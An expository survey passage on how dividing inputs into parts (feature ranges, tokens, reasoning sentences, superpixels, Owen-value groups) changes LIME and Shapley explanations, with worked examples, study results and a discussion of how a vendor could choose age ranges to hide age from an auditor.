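Suppose a food product contains 70 g of sugar per 100 g and the analyst has divided the sugar column into ranges at 40 and 80 g. The part is "between 40 and 80 g of sugar". Any product in that range gets a 1 and any other gets a 0, so a product with no sugar and one that is pure sugar both get a 0. To query the model, the software has to turn the 0 back into an amount of sugar, so it picks one of the other ranges at random and draws a value from it. Because of these random choices, two runs can give different explanations.

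Merging the other ranges can also hide an effect completely. For example, a model might use only sugar and return 0 below 40 g, 0.5 between 40 and 80 g, and 1 above 80 g. If the random values fall equally often above and below that middle range, the average answer is 0.5 with the part switched off, the same as with it on, so sugar gets a score of zero.

By default, LIME cuts each column into quarters that hold equal numbers of rows, without using the model's predictions. Sokol and Flach compared this with decision trees, which choose their cuts so that the rows in each box have similar outcomes. They measured how mixed the outcomes in each box were on four public datasets, covering wines, breast tumours, Boston house prices and diabetes. The trees separated the outcomes as well as the quarter cuts did, with far fewer boxes. Over the whole house-price dataset, a tree needed 80 boxes to do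 better than quarter cuts did with 441. Over the diabetes dataset, it needed 224 boxes to do better than quarter cuts did with 428.

The comparison somewhat favors the trees, whose cuts were fitted to the outcomes of the same rows used to score them. But the result for the quarter cuts is poor even without the comparison. The Boston data has only 506 rows, so with 441 boxes most rows are alone in a box, and a box with one row gives no general information about the model. Sokol and Flach also used the true outcomes in place of a model's predictions, so the experiment tests how well the boxes can follow some pattern in the data rather than any particular model.

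Even good cuts do not settle the scores. Take two columns and a surrogate without the constant $b$. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of sampled rows that fall in the explained range of both columns, $n_{10}$ the number in the first range only, and $n_{01}$ the number in the second only. Let $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$ be the model's average answers over all rows in the first and second range. The weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that fit best are the solution of

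$$\theta_1 + \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}}\,\theta_2 = \bar y_1, \qquad \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{01}}\,\theta_1 + \theta_2 = \bar y_2 .$$

The row counts appear in both equations, so the scores depend on which rows the software samples. For example, suppose the model outputs 0.8 when both columns are in range, 0.8 when only the first is, and 0.5 when only the second is. With 4, 4 and 8 rows of these kinds, the scores are 0.60 and 0.40. With 12, 4 and 4 rows, they are 0.59 and 0.29. The second column loses more than a quarter of its importance even though the model is the same. Sokol and Flach point out that someone could use this to manipulate an explanation. For tabular data, they recommend using a decision tree as the surrogate, because a tree makes its own cuts and does not have to merge everything outside the explained range.

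### Tokens are not words

Language models process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, but rarer words are split into fragments. A method that scores the model's actual input will therefore score fragments of these rarer words rather than whole words.

*DePass* (2025), which traces a model's output back through its internal computation, includes the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of". The tokenizer splits the first word into "Catal" and "onia", which get scores of 6.16 and 1.27. The word "belongs" gets 1.75, so a ranking by token puts "onia", part of the place name, below a verb of little interest. The tokenizer splits the name of the actress Danielle Darrieux into five tokens: "Daniel", "le", "Dar", "rie" and "ux".

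Fragments fail two of the conditions for a good part. Nobody understands "onia" alone, and deleting it leaves "Catal", which is not a meaningful input. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a group of tokens that share only the ending "em", and the language model assigned to describe such groups may also struggle with this kind of input.

The usual fix is to combine the scores. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the scores of all fragments in a word, after separating run-together strings such as "dmnboasted". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead averages token scores to get scores for sentences. The choice matters, since "Catalonia" has a total of 7.43 but an average of 3.72. Totals favour long units, while averages lower the score of a unit that has one strong token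 among weak ones. Either score may differ from the effect of deleting the whole word, because the fragments of a word are likely to act jointly, like the two switches of the staircase lamp.

Splitting also causes problems in the output. Explaining why a model wrote a certain word requires the probability of that word, but the fragments that spell it may be only the start of a longer word. For example, the Italian *professore* (a male professor) is the first part of *professoressa* (a female one). *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), which explains speech-to-text models, therefore counts a word as complete only if a new word or punctuation mark follows. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) simplifies the problem by explaining only the first fragment of a split word.

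Fragments can be more useful than whole words, though. Turkish expresses negation with a suffix inside the verb, so splitting at spaces can never isolate it. In the examples in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026), where the tokens follow such meaningful units, the negation suffixes get high scores that a reader can make sense of. But most tokenizers split by frequency, so their tokens match meaningful units only by chance.

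### Units for long texts

Words are also too small for many purposes. A reader who wants to know why a model summarised a ten-page report the way it did would learn little from 5,000 words coloured by importance, and scoring them all takes thousands of queries. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, by Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), starts with paragraphs or sentences and divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. They say it is unclear which level is most useful to a user.

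The best unit can also depend on the scoring method. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces statements by AI agents back to earlier turns in a conversation, and compares scoring words with scoring sentences. For a method that averages the model's attention (the weights it gives to earlier tokens), sentences did better than words by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 in one collection of conversations and by 0.13 in another. Attention tends to concentrate on punctuation and common words, and using sentences evens this out. For a method that repeatedly samples parts of the text, words did better but took far more computation. The comparison covered only 122 statements, but it suggests that no unit is best in general.

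Results at different levels may not agree. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines language models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing and then explain their decisions. The models' scores for whole table entries often had close to zero correlation with their scores for tokens. Since the models were explaining themselves, the low correlation could be due to unreliable reports as much as to the change of unit.

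### Steps of reasoning

Deciding what counts as a unit has become pressing now that some models write out long reasoning before they answer. *TRACES* (2026) finds no consensus in the literature on what a reasoning step is. Most researchers split the text at blank lines, which *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls a "commonly accepted default", though it adds that few have tested it. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that blank lines can fall in the middle of a piece of code, a derivation or a list of cases, so it splits only where a sentence has ended. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) uses a language model to mark the boundaries without rewriting the text.

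*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) compared paragraphs and sentences as units for labelling a sample of 100 reasoning texts. It found that 73.2% of paragraphs contained a single kind of mental process, such as deduction or checking, compared with 89.0% of sentences. However, splitting the texts into sentences increased the average number of units to label per text from 112 to 182.

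In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue for treating sentences as the parts of a model's written reasoning, because sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to mix several steps. Their study also avoids deleting anything. They took ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

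To score a sentence $S_i$, they cut the text just before it and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation begins with a replacement sentence $T_i$ of the model's own and runs on to a final answer. They did the same with $S_i$ left in place and compared the two distributions of answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

$A$ is the final answer with the sentence, $A'$ is the answer without it, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ, where 0 means no difference. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements with a different meaning. Without this condition, a sentence that the model would write again would look unimportant.

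This deals well with the problem of removal because it compares two texts that the model could have written itself, so nothing is left blank or painted over. But it takes a lot of computation. Twenty texts with 144 sentences each and 100 continuations per sentence require up to 288,000 continuations, and doing the same for every token would require 29 times as many.

Sentences that set out a plan and sentences that express doubt or backtrack ("Wait...") had the most influence on the answer, while calculations had less. When the researchers instead interrupted the model after each sentence and demanded an immediate answer, calculations had the most influence. The two results are compatible. A calculation changes what the model would answer at that moment, but if the plan already makes the calculation inevitable, replacing one sentence of it has little effect on the final answer.

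As a check, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The two methods agreed in direction for 19 of the 20 texts, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. This is some support, but with a correlation that low, the methods can still disagree considerably about any particular sentence. The main results come from only ten problems.

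The finding about "Wait" depends on the choice of unit. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) uses larger units, each containing a plan and its execution. It instructs the language model that marks these units to merge sentences such as "Wait" or "Let me check" with their neighbours. Explanations built on those units could not single out the sentence where the model's reasoning changed direction. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) uses some units smaller than a sentence, for instance by splitting a sentence that contains both an assumption and its consequence.

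Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply LIME's method with reasoning steps as the parts. They delete one step at a time, measure how much less likely each later step becomes, and fit a weighted sum. This requires no new text, so it takes far less computation than generating 100 continuations per sentence. On four models and five sets of questions, deleting this method's top-ranked steps nearly always reduced the probability of later steps more than deleting the top-ranked steps from Bogdan and colleagues' attention-blocking method. The test probably favors the deletion method, because it deletes steps in the same way. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried several ways to remove a single step, including deleting it and replacing it with "Let me think...", and lists these experiments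 among its negative results.

### Are the defaults good enough?

The case for default parts is mainly practical, since they work immediately on any text or image. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) concedes that the best parts often depend on the user, the application or even the individual input, so tailoring them on a large scale is impractical without a specific use in mind.

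They can also reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94% of the test posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the same classifier got only 57.3% right, while a version trained without many of these words got 69.0%. Crowd workers who were not experts in machine learning improved the bad classifier over three rounds just by striking out suspicious words. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so producing one improved classifier took just under eleven minutes of work.

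Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on simple classifiers whose important features they knew, and it found over 90% of those features. This is limited evidence for LIME, because the classifiers took individual words as their input, so the default parts were exactly the parts that the models used. The test shows that LIME can score the right parts when it is given them, but it doesn't show what happens when a model uses something else. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of superpixels can explain.

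Sokol and Flach complain that researchers reuse the defaults without asking whether they fit. Recent work on reasoning supports this to some extent. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses sentences as its basic units because earlier papers did. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) observes that existing work treats steps as interpretable units, and that readable steps tempt people to think they are seeing how the model reached its answer.

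How much the choice of unit matters depends on the use, and for overall statistics it may make little difference. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, switching from paragraphs to sentences shifted the share of any kind of mental process by at most 6.15 points. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) shortened reasoning texts using several measures of importance. The measures agreed on 70 to 80% of the steps to keep, and the choice among them hardly affected accuracy, though it mattered a great deal when the units were tokens.

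But a default can also fail without anyone noticing. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce an earlier result using software that split solutions into steps at blank lines. One model often left out the blank lines, so the software treated each of those solutions as a single step. As a result, 185 of 1,319 problems (14%) dropped out of the analysis for that model, while almost none did for some others. Repeating the analysis with a different way of splitting the text would show whether the result holds. The researchers had planned such a check in advance but had not run it when they published.

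## How the choice of parts changes the explanation

Two analysts can explain the same output of the same model with the same scoring rule and still disagree because they divided the input differently. The Shapley value is a good example because it can be calculated exactly for a small number of parts, which rules out random sampling and a badly fitting surrogate as causes of the disagreement.

### Cutting one part in two

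Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ parts, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the parts in $S$ are present, minus its output when none are. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the effect of adding part $i$ to the parts in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$.

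Suppose a program outputs 1 if a form contains both a name and an address, and 0 otherwise. The two parts can be added in two orders, and whichever comes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so averaging over the orders gives each part 1/2. If we split the address into a street and a town, both of which the program needs, there are three parts and six orders. Only the last part in each order raises the output, and each part is last in two of the six, so each gets 1/3. The program and the form haven't changed, but the name's share has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3 and the address now has 2/3 in total. If the address were split into nine necessary pieces, the name would get 1/10.

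Splitting B can also raise A's score. If the program accepted either the street or the town as an address, A would get 2/3 and the two pieces 1/6 each, because A would complete the form in every order where it isn't first. If each piece supplied half of B's effect, A would keep its 1/2. With the address left whole, all three programs get the same explanation, 1/2 for A and 1/2 for B.

So adding up the scores of the pieces doesn't generally give the score of the whole. *groupShapley* (2021) proves that the two are equal if the groups of features are statistically independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. The program that checks the form is not such a sum, because the name has no effect without the address.

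The shift results from the conditions that define the Shapley value. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) lists four: the scores add up to the output, the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores, parts with identical effects get equal scores, and a part that never has an effect gets zero. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. The third condition treats every part as an equal, so a part that is split counts as several parts instead of one.

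### Groups, and who supplies them

The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed the Owen value in 1977 as a version of the Shapley value that respects given groups. *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) describes it as the Shapley value applied twice. The first round divides the output among whole groups. If the name is in one group and the street and town are in another, each group gets 1/2. The second round divides each group's share among its members, based on what each subset of the group would have got in the first round without the other members. The street and the town would each have got nothing alone, so they split their group's 1/2 equally. The name therefore gets 1/2, and the street and the town get 1/4 each.

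Counting only the orders that keep a group together gives the same numbers. Two of the six orders put A between B1 and B2, which leaves four. A is last in two of these, and B1 and B2 are last in one each. In general, the Owen values within a group add up to that group's Shapley value. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses this property to divide an event's score among the features that describe it.

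This repairs the example only because we said that the street and the town belong together. The formula accepts any other grouping just as readily:

| Groups | A (name) | B1 (street) | B2 (town) |
|---|---|---|---|
| each part alone | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A / B1 and B2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A and B1 / B2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Giving every group the same weight is also a choice. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga study two alternatives that weight groups by their size, and both give each part 1/3, as if there were no groups. They think equal weights suit negotiations between representatives with equal power, while weights by size suit something like parties in a parliament. Neither case helps much in choosing weights for a street and a town. One of the alternatives would also be a poor choice for explaining models because it can give credit to a part that has no effect. If the output needs both A and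 B, and a third part C has no effect but is in B's group, C still gets 1/12.

For images, the usual supplier of groups is a piece of software. SHAP's standard explainer for images uses the Owen value and gets its groups by halving the picture into smaller and smaller rectangles, whatever the picture shows. Zhou, Xiao and Weng object that such rectangles can cut through objects, and that superpixels can too. (They also argue that the Shapley value wrongly gives zero to pixels that matter only as a group. This seems to be a mistake. If adding the whole group changes the output, then adding its pixels one at a time must change it at some step, and the pixel added at that step does have an effect.)

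Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, kept the Owen formula but built the groups by merging neighbouring regions with similar colours. They asked 20 people to rank four explanations for each of four pictures by how much they helped them understand the model's prediction. The version with colour-based groups came first in 51% of the rankings, and the version with rectangles in 6%. People may like highlights that follow the outline of an object, so this is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness. However, the colour-based groups also did better on automatic tests that added and removed pixels.

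The problem is harder to ignore in models that take both pictures and text, because one image can consist of over a thousand tokens and a question of perhaps ten. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, wanted to measure how much such models rely on what is usually true, for instance by answering "yellow" when asked about the colour of a banana that isn't yellow. They kept each token of the question as one part but merged neighbouring image patches into larger parts, to keep text and image in balance. Their measure combines the average score of a text part with the average score of an image part. It works well as a warning sign. On a test set designed to test for this reliance, the models got 96% of answers right in the tenth of cases with the lowest measured reliance and 15% in the tenth with the highest. But the values depend on how the patches are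 merged. If the patches act separately, merging them in groups of four multiplies the average image score by four.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) treats the whole image as one part and the whole text as another. It calculates exact Shapley values for these two parts, then rescales the scores of the image tokens so that they add up to the image's value. Dividing the image more finely therefore cannot change its total share relative to the text.

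Readers can also choose the parts themselves. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people divide a text into segments before the software scores them. In a user study, participants found the resulting explanations more useful than those from two automatic methods, one of them a version of SHAP that makes its own groups, but this is again evidence about plausibility.

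### Age ranges and merged races

The scores for a table also depend on how its columns are represented, as Hwang, Bell and colleagues show in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025).

In an invented example, a lender rejects Ann, who is 30. The other applicants are 40, 50 and 40. The lender worries that Ann's age will look like the reason for the rejection, so it replaces exact ages with "below 50" and "50 and above". Ann is now in the same age group as two of the three other applicants, so her age no longer stands out.

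Suppose the lender's model adds one point per year of age to whatever it adds for other features. In such a sum, if the features are independent, a feature's Shapley value is its contribution minus its average contribution. The average age is 40, so Ann's age scores 30 − 40 = −10. If we replace each age with the median of its range, which is 40 for the three younger applicants and 50 for the oldest, the average becomes 42.5 and Ann's age scores 40 − 42.5 = −2.5. The importance of her age falls by three quarters, although the model still adds one point per year.

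Hwang and colleagues then used two sets of US census data from Virginia. The first covers 46,144 people with eight features and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The second covers 25,524 people with 16 features and is used to predict whether a person has public health insurance. The models were XGBoost classifiers, which combine many decision trees. For one person in the income data, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. Without changing the model, the researchers then divided age into 12 equally wide ranges and used the median age in each. The weight of age fell to 0.37, and it ranked fifth.

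Across the whole income dataset, age moved by as many as 20 places for some people. This is possible with eight features because each category, such as each occupation, has its own column. Where age had been the top feature, it often dropped three to five places. These results are weaker evidence than the single case because the researchers trained a new model for every set of ranges. A model that sees only a few broad ranges can't use a person's exact age, so some of the drop may occur because the model relies less on age.

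The importance of race also depends on how its categories are drawn. The baseline had four categories: White, Black, Asian and Other. When the models were again retrained, this time with any one category kept separate and the other three merged, the average importance of race fell. Even the baseline divides race into parts, since each category becomes a separate yes-or-no column. In a simpler case that Hwang and colleagues mention, smoking has one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker", and SHAP may credit the same fact twice or put all the credit on one column. For race, they add up the columns' scores. This is sensible, but by the argument about the street and the town, the total need not equal the score that race would get as a single part.

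### Hiding a protected attribute

Sokol and Flach warned that someone could manipulate a tabular explanation by choosing which rows to sample. Hwang and colleagues carried out a similar manipulation by choosing the ranges. In their scenario, a vendor wants to hide from an auditor that its model uses age. The auditor can query the model and run SHAP on any person in the data, but gets the data only after the vendor has prepared it. The vendor trains the model only once, on exact ages.

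The vendor only has to look for ranges that push age down the ranking. Hwang and colleagues did this with Bayesian optimisation, a search method for cases where each try takes a lot of time or computation, and allowed it 300 tries. To keep the explanations believable, they required the ranges to score at least as high on fidelity as ranges of equal width. Fidelity is their term for the share of people for whom the scores still add up to the model's original decision.

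The age ranges found by the search placed age lower than the original values did, and in most cases lower than ranges of equal width did. Fidelity on the income data was 88.6% with two ranges and about 94.6% with seven. On the insurance data it was between 94% and 98%. Race has no boundaries to move, so the researchers tried merging its categories in different ways. Merging the White and Black categories brought the importance of race close to zero on the insurance data, with a fidelity of 98%.

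Fidelity is a lenient test because it checks only the final yes or no. A vendor can move credit from age to education without changing any decision the scores add up to. But with two age ranges, the manipulated explanation contradicts the model's decision for about one person in nine in the income data, and an auditor who compared the two on the original data would notice.

This attack is worrying because each step looks like ordinary data preparation. Analysts routinely group ages into ranges and often merge small categories. An auditor who found odd boundaries, say at 23 and 61, would have trouble proving that the vendor chose them to deceive.

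### Different outlines on the same image

*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compares four algorithms for drawing superpixels. The researchers trained a network to recognise malaria in images of blood cells, and it classified 96% of test images correctly. They took 100 images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of the parasite, and marked the relevant area by hand. For each of the 85 images that the network classified correctly, they ran LIME with each algorithm and compared the top-scoring superpixel with the marked area. They divided the area of overlap by the total area the two covered, so a value of 1 is a perfect match.

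| Algorithm | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Quick-Shift, LIME's default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quick-Shift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

Quick-Shift, the algorithm that LIME uses by default, overlapped least with the human markings, and Compact-Watershed overlapped most. But Schallner and colleagues had tuned every algorithm except the default version of Quick-Shift to maximise this overlap. Tuning alone raised Quick-Shift's score from 0.52 to 0.89, most of the way to Compact-Watershed's score, so the settings mattered more than the algorithm. The researchers also warn that the ranking may not carry over to other tasks. Compact-Watershed draws small, even regions, which suit a parasite in a cell but might work badly for large, uneven features.

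A high overlap doesn't show faithfulness, because the network may have used something else, such as a stain at the edge of the cell.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, evaluated explanations without using human judgement. They combined different ways of cutting up an image, selecting altered copies and calculating scores into more than 300 procedures, and tested them on three image classifiers and 1,000 photographs. To judge an explanation, they covered the image in ten steps, once starting with the pixels ranked least important and once with those ranked most important, and compared how much the classifier's answer changed. They covered the same share of pixels at each step, so the test was the same however they had cut up the image.

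Replacing a plain grid of 49 squares with a similar number of superpixels raised the result for LIME's scores from 15.0% to 17.4%, and for SHAP's from 14.6% to 17.5%. Switching between the four main scoring rules on the same grid changed the result by at most 1.2 points. The number of altered copies mattered more than the choice of parts or scoring rule. Researchers who publish a new scoring rule often compare it with the whole of LIME or SHAP, including how each divides the image, and Pihlgren and Främling suggest that some of the reported gains may come from dividing the image differently.

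### Superpixels on documents

A scanned invoice has no objects with coloured surfaces, so superpixels suit it badly. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 320,000 scanned pages of 16 types and explained its answers with LIME. They concentrated on invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the classifier often confused. Besides Quick-Shift and SLIC, they tried a plain grid, the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, and combinations of boxes and grids. They switched parts off by turning them black.

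They ran LIME repeatedly on the same page to see whether it would rank the parts in the same order (1 means always). They also measured how much of the variation in the classifier's answers the weighted sum captured, and they restored the parts of a blacked-out page from most to least important, where a high average probability is good, or deleted them in the same order, where a low one is good. Some of their results:

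| Parts | Agreement between runs | Fit | Restoring | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick-Shift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one part | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that parts should follow the structure of the document. In the table, text boxes have the best scores for restoring and deleting, which supports this, but the most stable explanations came from the 4 × 4 grid, which ignores what is on the page. Runs that combined text boxes with a fine grid agreed less than runs with SLIC. Stability seems to depend largely on having few parts, since LIME then has fewer weights to estimate from the same number of altered copies.

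The fifth row is odder because adding a single part, the rest of the page, cut the score for restoring from 0.76 to 0.18. This is probably because, with text boxes alone, the lines and margins around the text stay visible throughout, so the classifier never sees a fully black page. If so, the rows come from somewhat different tests, a problem that Pihlgren and Främling's procedure doesn't have.

The strongest evidence in the study is about a known flaw in the data. Many of the pages carry an identification code that reveals the document's type, and earlier research showed that covering the codes makes classifiers less accurate. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. When the parts were text boxes, the code was the most important one on 15 pages. With SLIC regions, the code was in the top five on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39, and on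 one page it ranked 71st. The code is small, so SLIC tends to merge it with the empty paper around it.

They picked the 15 pages because the text boxes had flagged the code, so the comparison favours the text boxes. They also don't report how often SLIC found a code that the boxes missed. But the earlier experiments with covered codes make a false alarm by the boxes unlikely.

### Do the explanations just answer different questions?

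One could reply that all these differences are harmless. How much the name matters next to the address is a different question from how much it matters next to the street and the town, so the answers 1/2 and 1/3 don't contradict each other.

This reply is right about the form. Both scores are exact, and nothing about the program is in dispute. Removing the name drops the output from 1 to 0 however we split the address. Only the division of credit changes, and a reader who knows the parts can see why. The reply also works when the question determines the parts, as when someone asks whether an answer came from the image or the text. Comparisons between cases are usually safe too, as long as we divide the inputs the same way each time. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues can use their measure to find suspicious answers even though merging patches differently would change every value.

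The reply fails for the auditor, who wants to know whether the model's decisions depend on age. For a fixed model, that question has one answer, whatever ranges the vendor uses. The vendor's explanation answers a different question, roughly how much a person's age range matters compared with the typical range, but the auditor will probably read "age ranks fifth" as a statement about the model.

The failure with the identification codes is a more common kind, because it doesn't require anyone to deceive. SLIC's scores may correctly describe how much each irregular patch of paper matters, but an analyst looking for shortcuts still can't tell that the code is one, because none of the patches is the code. Stating the parts openly helps less here than it does with the form, because the analyst can see the outlines of the patches but would notice that the code has no outline of its own only if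 they already suspected it.

Some of the disagreement occurs even when the question is the same. Two LIME runs on the same page with the same Quick-Shift regions have an agreement of 0.43, which means that many of the results are unreliable.

For age, the auditor could use the direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which here means changing people's ages and counting how many decisions change. This test needs no age ranges, but it does need the original data, which the vendor in the scenario never hands over. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model.

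## Parts defined by domain experts

The vendor in the auditing scenario chose its age ranges to make age look unimportant, and LIME's default ranges depend only on row counts. People who work in a field often already have better ranges. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes child welfare workers who relied on groups such as infant, toddler and teenager when they read a model's explanations. These groups match stages of child development, so the workers already knew what each one meant.

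### What users need from a feature

Zytek and colleagues draw on five projects with experts who had no background in machine learning. In one, on child welfare, a model with over 400 features gave each report of possible abuse a risk score from 1 to 20, which social workers used when deciding whether to investigate. Most of their confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation, even though people had made every feature by hand and labelled it in English. The workers preferred plain statements such as "the child has no siblings" to labels such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

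Experts in the other projects wanted different things. People who ran online courses found broad concepts most useful, such as "participation", which combines hours of video watched with homework attempts. Clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery wanted finer detail, because they learned more from a patient's full pulse signal than from its average. Security analysts preferred raw network logs to summary features because they had to check which web addresses a suspect computer had contacted. Satellite operators asked to see which values were real measurements and which had been filled in by software.

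Zytek and colleagues therefore split "interpretable" into several properties. Developers mainly need features that predict the outcome and that the model can take as input. Decision makers need features that are worded naturally and refer to things they can reason about. They may also need to trace a feature back to the raw data or recompute it. A feature called "test grade over time" clearly comes from test grades, but nobody can recompute it without knowing whether it is a slope or a difference from the average.

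Another property is that users have reason to believe the feature is related to the outcome. One child welfare expert saw that missing dates of birth for two parents lowered the risk score considerably, "which I can't imagine is protective". The expert understood the feature but could not make sense of its effect. Leaving the feature out would have made the explanation easier to accept but less faithful, because the model used it.

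Some changes help readers without affecting the scores, such as converting a standardised number back to its original units, but others do affect them. For example, Zytek and colleagues suggest adding up the counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals so that the workers have less to read. But if the model uses the three counts separately, adding up their Shapley values may not give the right score for the total, as with the street and the town.

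These lessons come from experience with particular users, and little other research existed to compare them with. Zytek and colleagues found that, of 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, only 30 defined or measured the term even briefly, and only one measured interpretability directly with users.

### Six tasks with expert parts

Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, tried to measure how well a set of parts matches what experts look for. Each part is a group of small elements, such as pixels or words. An algorithm proposes the groups without seeing the experts' answers, and a formula then scores them. There are six tasks:

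| Task | Inputs | What experts look for | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to cut in gallbladder surgery | 1,015 video images | liver, gallbladder, hepatocystic triangle | surgeons' outlines |
| Diagnosis from chest X-rays | 28,868 images | 14 structures, such as the lungs and heart | a segmentation model's outlines |
| Properties of the universe | 110,000 simulated maps of matter | empty regions (voids) and dense ones (clusters) | rule |
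| Type of astronomical object | 7,848 simulated brightness records | periods of steady change at one wavelength | rule |
| Politeness | 22,800 snippets in four languages | kinds of words, such as apologies | rule |
| Emotion | 58,000 Reddit comments | words with a similar emotional tone | rule |

Where outlines exist, the score of a group $\hat g$ is its overlap with the best-matching expert region $g^*$:

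$$\mathrm{ExpertAlign}(\hat g, x) = \max_{g^*} \frac{|\hat g \cap g^*|}{|\hat g \cup g^*|}.$$

Suppose a surgeon's outline of the gallbladder contains 100 pixels and the algorithm's region contains 80, of which 60 are inside the outline. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the score is 60/120 = 0.5.

For the other four tasks, Jin and colleagues worked with experts to write a rule that scores any group directly. The rule for the maps of matter, for instance, multiplies the share of a group's pixels that belong to voids or clusters by a measure of how purely those pixels belong to one or the other.

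The FIXScore of a whole set of groups $\hat G$ is then

$$\mathrm{FIXScore} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_d}{d}, \qquad a_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{\hat g \,\ni\, i} \mathrm{ExpertAlign}(\hat g, x),$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels or words and $m_i$ is the number of groups that contain element $i$. Each element gets the average score of its groups, $a_i$, or 0 if it is in none, and the FIXScore is the average over all elements. Repeating a perfect set of groups does not raise the score, while covering a new part of the input usually does.

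The chest X-ray regions are "expert" only in a loose sense. Radiologists talk about lungs and clavicles, but an existing segmentation model, rather than a radiologist, drew the outlines. Jin and colleagues used the model because they found no dataset with both diagnoses and outlines of the anatomy. As a result, an algorithm that found the true edge of a lung would score lower wherever the segmentation model had missed it.

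### Why the whole image scores so well

Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods match expert knowledge poorly. Their results include two simple comparisons, random groups and a single group that contains the entire input:

| Task | Entire input as one part | Random groups | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.36 (Segment Anything) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.34 (Quickshift) |
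| Maps of matter | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 (Watershed) |
| Astronomical objects | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.26 (clustering) |
| Politeness | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 (single words) |
| Emotion | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 (single words) |

On the surgery images, leaving the picture whole did better than every method that divided it. Segment Anything, a large model that outlines objects, scored 0.36, and Quickshift scored 0.27. But an explanation whose only part is the entire image would be useless to a surgeon.

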